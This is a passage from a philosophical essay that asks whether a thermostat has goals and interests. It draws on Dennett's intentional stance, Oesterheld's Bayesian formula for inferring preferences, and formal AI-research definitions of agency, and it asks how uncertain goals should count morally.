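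Malfunctions raise a similar problem. If we know what the maker wanted, we can say that in the candle case the thermostat was badly placed, while the stuck contact is a fault in the thermostat itself. Nothing in the cave supports that distinction. The device's own past doesn't provide a standard for failure either. If it switches on and off for ten years and then sticks, it has changed, but a river that changes course hasn't failed at anything. We could equally say that the stuck thermostat now aims to keep the heater on and does so perfectly.

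Someone who believes in internal goals could fairly reply that the device compares its setting only with the sensor, so the sensor's temperature must be the target. This makes the goal more definite, but it oddly implies that when the window is open and the room is stuck at 16 °C, lighting a candle beside the box would be as good for the thermostat as closing the window. It's also unclear why the target should be the strip's temperature rather than how far it bends, since the contact responds only to the bend. A thumb could bend the strip without the usual change in temperature, just as a candle could warm the sensor while the room stays cold.

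### Dennett's thermostat

The best-known discussion of what a thermostat wants is Dennett's essay *True Believers* (1981), later chapter 2 of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he considers it the main statement of his position. To take the intentional stance towards a thing is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in enough detail, really does have beliefs. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts only what we already knew.

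Dennett first allows the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then decides this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. That leaves a sort of form with blanks in it: something is too far one way or the other, and there is something to do about it. The same control mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

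Richer connections to the world narrow the range of goals a device could be said to have. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also imagines it choosing its fuel, buying from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though Dennett says others always remain possible in principle.

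Dennett thinks that even a simple thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler, the one it controls. Similarly, we can say that the thermostat in the cave regulates heat there, and not water or trains, without mentioning a designer, because its sensor hangs in the cave's air and its contact controls the cave's heat. But the device is connected to the air only through its sensor, so the connection doesn't tell us whether it aims to keep the air or the sensor warm. If the thermostat had Dennett's eye, and turned up the heat when it saw people shivering although its sensor read 20 °C, we would have a reason to think that it was aiming to warm the room.

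Dennett thinks that even for people, when two interpretations work equally well, and better than any others, there may be no further fact about which is right, although it is an objective fact that both work. On that view, there is no hidden fact about whether the simple thermostat's goal is a warm room or a warm sensor.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all this behaviour, so saying that the animal wants food adds something to the chemical explanations. A thermostat seems to fail this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett could answer that thermostats with metal strips and thermostats with computers share a pattern that no single mechanism explains. That is a reason to use the word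 "goal" when comparing many devices, but it is less clearly a reason to think that any one of them has a goal.

### Oesterheld's formula

A preference utilitarian may not need to settle on a single goal if she can give each candidate a probability. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld 2018) proposes a way to assign these probabilities for any physical structure. Oesterheld works with cellular automata, which are model worlds made of cells that change state according to fixed rules. No part of such a world is labelled as an agent, so he needs a way to determine which patterns of cells have preferences and what those preferences are.

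Oesterheld represents each possible goal as a utility function $u$, which gives a score to every possible history of the world. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a structure $s$ has that goal is

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

Here $P(u)$ is how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher value. $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise $u$ would choose this structure. It is high if the structure serves the goal well and few others would do as well. $P(s)$ is the sum of $P(s \mid u)P(u)$ over all the goals, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Oesterheld also specifies the time at which the structure exists, which makes no difference here.)

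The structure's welfare in a history $h$ is then the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities:

$$U_s = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\,u(h).$$

Oesterheld compares histories by adding up the welfare of every structure that ever exists in each one. He doesn't first ask which structures are alive or conscious, because he thinks such properties are very difficult to define for physical systems in general. Including a meaningless clump of cells should not distort the sum, because its most probable utility functions should be "don't care" functions, which give every history the same score and so never affect a decision.

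Oesterheld doesn't apply this to thermostats, but a toy case shows how it would work. The priors and likelihoods here are purely illustrative.

| Possible goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor at 20 °C | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.0160 | 0.65 |
| Room at 20 °C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0080 | 0.32 |
| Indifference | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |

We get the last column by dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.0247. Someone who didn't care about temperature would be unlikely to choose this arrangement of parts, so looking at the device reduces the probability of indifference from 0.7 to 0.03. But it doesn't help us decide whether the target is the sensor or the room. The device suits both goals equally well, so the sensor is still twice as probable as the room.

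The priors also affect how confidently we can rule out indifference. Suppose we start 99.9% sure the thermostat is indifferent, and divide the remaining 0.1% between sensor and room in the same ratio of 2 to 1. After examining the device, we should still be about 93% sure it is indifferent. Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are ultimately subjective, so two people could examine the same thermostat, apply the formula correctly and disagree about whether it wants anything.

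### The designer in the formula

Giving the sensor and the room the same likelihood is questionable. Someone who wanted only the sensor at 20 °C could use a tiny heating element beside the metal strip instead of a boiler and radiators. Oesterheld's account supports this doubt, since the probability of choosing any one structure falls when many others would serve the goal as well. If we reduce the sensor's likelihood to 0.01 and change nothing else, the posteriors become about 0.19 for the sensor and 0.75 for the room.

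That argument works only if $s$ includes the boiler. The box on the wall could control either a boiler or a tiny heating element, so the box alone gives us no reason to change the likelihoods. The most probable goal therefore depends on what we count as part of the thermostat.

To compare the likelihoods, we had to ask what a person with a certain aim would have built, which is how the formula is meant to work. Oesterheld says that a purely physical world contains only the structure, and that its "true intentions" do not really exist. To give the probabilities a meaning, he treats "$u$ is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "maximising $u$ was the goal of an entity that chose this structure".

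This brings back a designer, though only a hypothetical one. The thermostat in the cave needs no actual maker, so it can have the same probable goals as its factory-made twin. Basl and Sandler would deny this. A follower of Taylor can point out that we have found a goal an imaginary designer might have had, and ask why it should be the thermostat's own. Oesterheld could answer that the designer is just a way of measuring how well the structure suits a goal.

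The problem with that answer is that a thing can suit a goal without having it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Somebody who wanted to stop the water might well choose that rock, so the formula assigns some probability to the rock wanting the water to stop. A low prior for such a specific goal might keep this probability small, but it wouldn't explain why the rock has no such goal.

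### Formal tests of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes the rock, which would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. To test a thermostat, they imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would go on switching as before, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them. This is close to Taylor's view of machines, although their definition doesn't depend on who benefits.

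A similar test could show whether the goal is a warm room or just a warm sensor. Suppose the designers learn that their customers keep candles on the shelf below the thermostat. They will add a second sensor across the room if they want warm rooms, but not if they only want warm sensors. The test gives a clear answer because the designers can change their plans. The thermostat in the cave has no designers, so the test can't be applied to it.

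Other researchers in artificial intelligence use thermostats to test definitions of agency. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system: as a device, by giving the output that follows each input, or as an agent, by giving the goal it is trying to achieve. The paper starts with even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate which kind of description better explains the system's behaviour. A program that plays the board game Go is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing all its numerical settings. A falling stone is easier to describe by physics, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The paper places the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. If so, we can't clearly tell from a thermostat's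 behaviour whether to describe it as having a goal.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) give a firmer answer in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. (The first author is Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, not the philosopher Shelly Kagan.) They argue that an agent must be able to change its own rules for turning inputs into outputs in response to what it has done. They put ordinary on/off thermostats in the lowest of three classes, for systems with no memory, but "bang bang" thermostats in the middle class, for systems with memory and fixed rules. This is confusing because "bang-bang" just means switching fully on or fully off, as ordinary on/off thermostats do. The thermostat they simulate also switches at times that don't depend on its input, so it is more like a timer. An ordinary thermostat that switches on and off at different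 temperatures has one bit of memory, so it seems to belong in the middle class. In either class, it fails their condition for agency because its rule never changes. Kagan and colleagues add that their classes don't settle questions of moral status.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that thermostats are agents. It calls the set point a "minimal mandate" and the thermostat a delegated system, because the thermostat only compares the temperature with the set point. A mandate normally comes from somebody else, so this too fits the view that the goal belongs to the people the device serves.

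### Whether the answer depends on the observer

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame of reference we choose. Abel and colleagues take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to reach it. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. For example, we can draw a thermostat's boundary and interpret its goal in several ways. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also mention a mathematical result showing that, when we infer goals from behaviour, any behaviour is consistent with not caring about anything. To rule out such interpretations we need a further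 principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Oesterheld's formula uses priors for this.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a feature of the observer's perspective, when it should be a feature of the system. The objection has some force, but something can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 miles per hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Abel and colleagues admit that they haven't precisely defined a frame or formally proved their claim. Their argument does show that different definitions of a goal give different answers about thermostats, but not that every definition is equally good.

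More experiments would not settle which goal a device has. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who already knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. They show that she can always describe the system as having a goal and some beliefs, though the description may be trivial, and that in general several descriptions will fit. Each description combines a goal with beliefs about the surroundings, and changing both together can leave the predictions the same. For example, "it wants the room at 20 °C and believes that the sensor matches the room" predicts the same switching as "it wants the sensor at 20 °C". McGregor, timorl and Virgo still think that simple systems are worth studying, since a theory of agency should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent. The companion paper, *Formalising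 the intentional stance 2* (2025), also treats the intentional stance as optional.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse heading for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine replacing the mouse in the maze with a stone. Since the stone can't move, its best possible strategy for getting the cheese is the same as doing nothing. They conclude that goal-directedness only measures how well a model fits a system. We could similarly ask whether the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 °C tonight or whenever it is switched on.

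### Whether an uncertain goal counts for less

If uncertainty about the goal only spreads the moral weight across the possible goals, we can use Oesterheld's welfare formula with the original toy figures. Suppose each possible goal scores 1 when the thermostat achieves it and 0 when it doesn't, and indifference always scores 0. The thermostat's welfare is then about 0.97 on an ordinary evening, 0.65 with the candle beside the sensor, and 0 with the window open. Closing the window would be worth 0.97 and moving the candle 0.32, or a third as much. On Tomasik's view, we would then multiply both figures by the tiny weight he gives a thermostat.

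Multiplying by a probability is a sensible way to treat ignorance. If a patient who can't speak wants the window either open or shut, her wish matters even if we don't know which it is, and we should act on our best guess. But she has a definite wish, whereas Dennett and Oesterheld both suggest that a thermostat may have none beyond the descriptions that fit it. If so, a probability of 0.32 isn't the chance of being right about a hidden fact, and it is less obvious why we should multiply by it.

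An indefinite goal can still matter. In an example of Dennett's, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. She has no particular number in mind, but she is still worse off if he brings none. Similarly, closing the window serves the thermostat's goal whether that goal is a temperature for the room or for the sensor, and it does no harm if the goal is only for the contact to follow the sensor. So one could say that closing the window is good for the thermostat, but that there is no fact about whether moving the candle is good for it.

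Whether a goal can be read off the device alone depends on which descriptions we take seriously. We could also say that the thermostat wants to run the heater as much as possible, but believes that the heater would break if it ran at 20.5 °C or above, or if it restarted before the sensor had cooled to 19.5 °C. This description predicts exactly the same switching, but it implies that the open window is good for the thermostat, because the heater can run all night. We would reject it as absurdly complicated. But then what is good for the thermostat depends on our preference for simple descriptions, and we would need a reason to think that simplicity is a guide to what is good for it as well as to what it will do.

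The customer's case also differs because we already know that things can go well or badly for her, however many beans she wants. Sentientists and organisational theorists can say the same of a dog whose aims are unclear, because they don't base its interests on a precise description of its goals. Tomasik includes the thermostat only because it seems to have a preference. If nothing about the device makes one description of that preference correct, he can still give it a little weight, but he has to explain why a goal that depends on how we describe the device should give the stranger at the window any reason to act.
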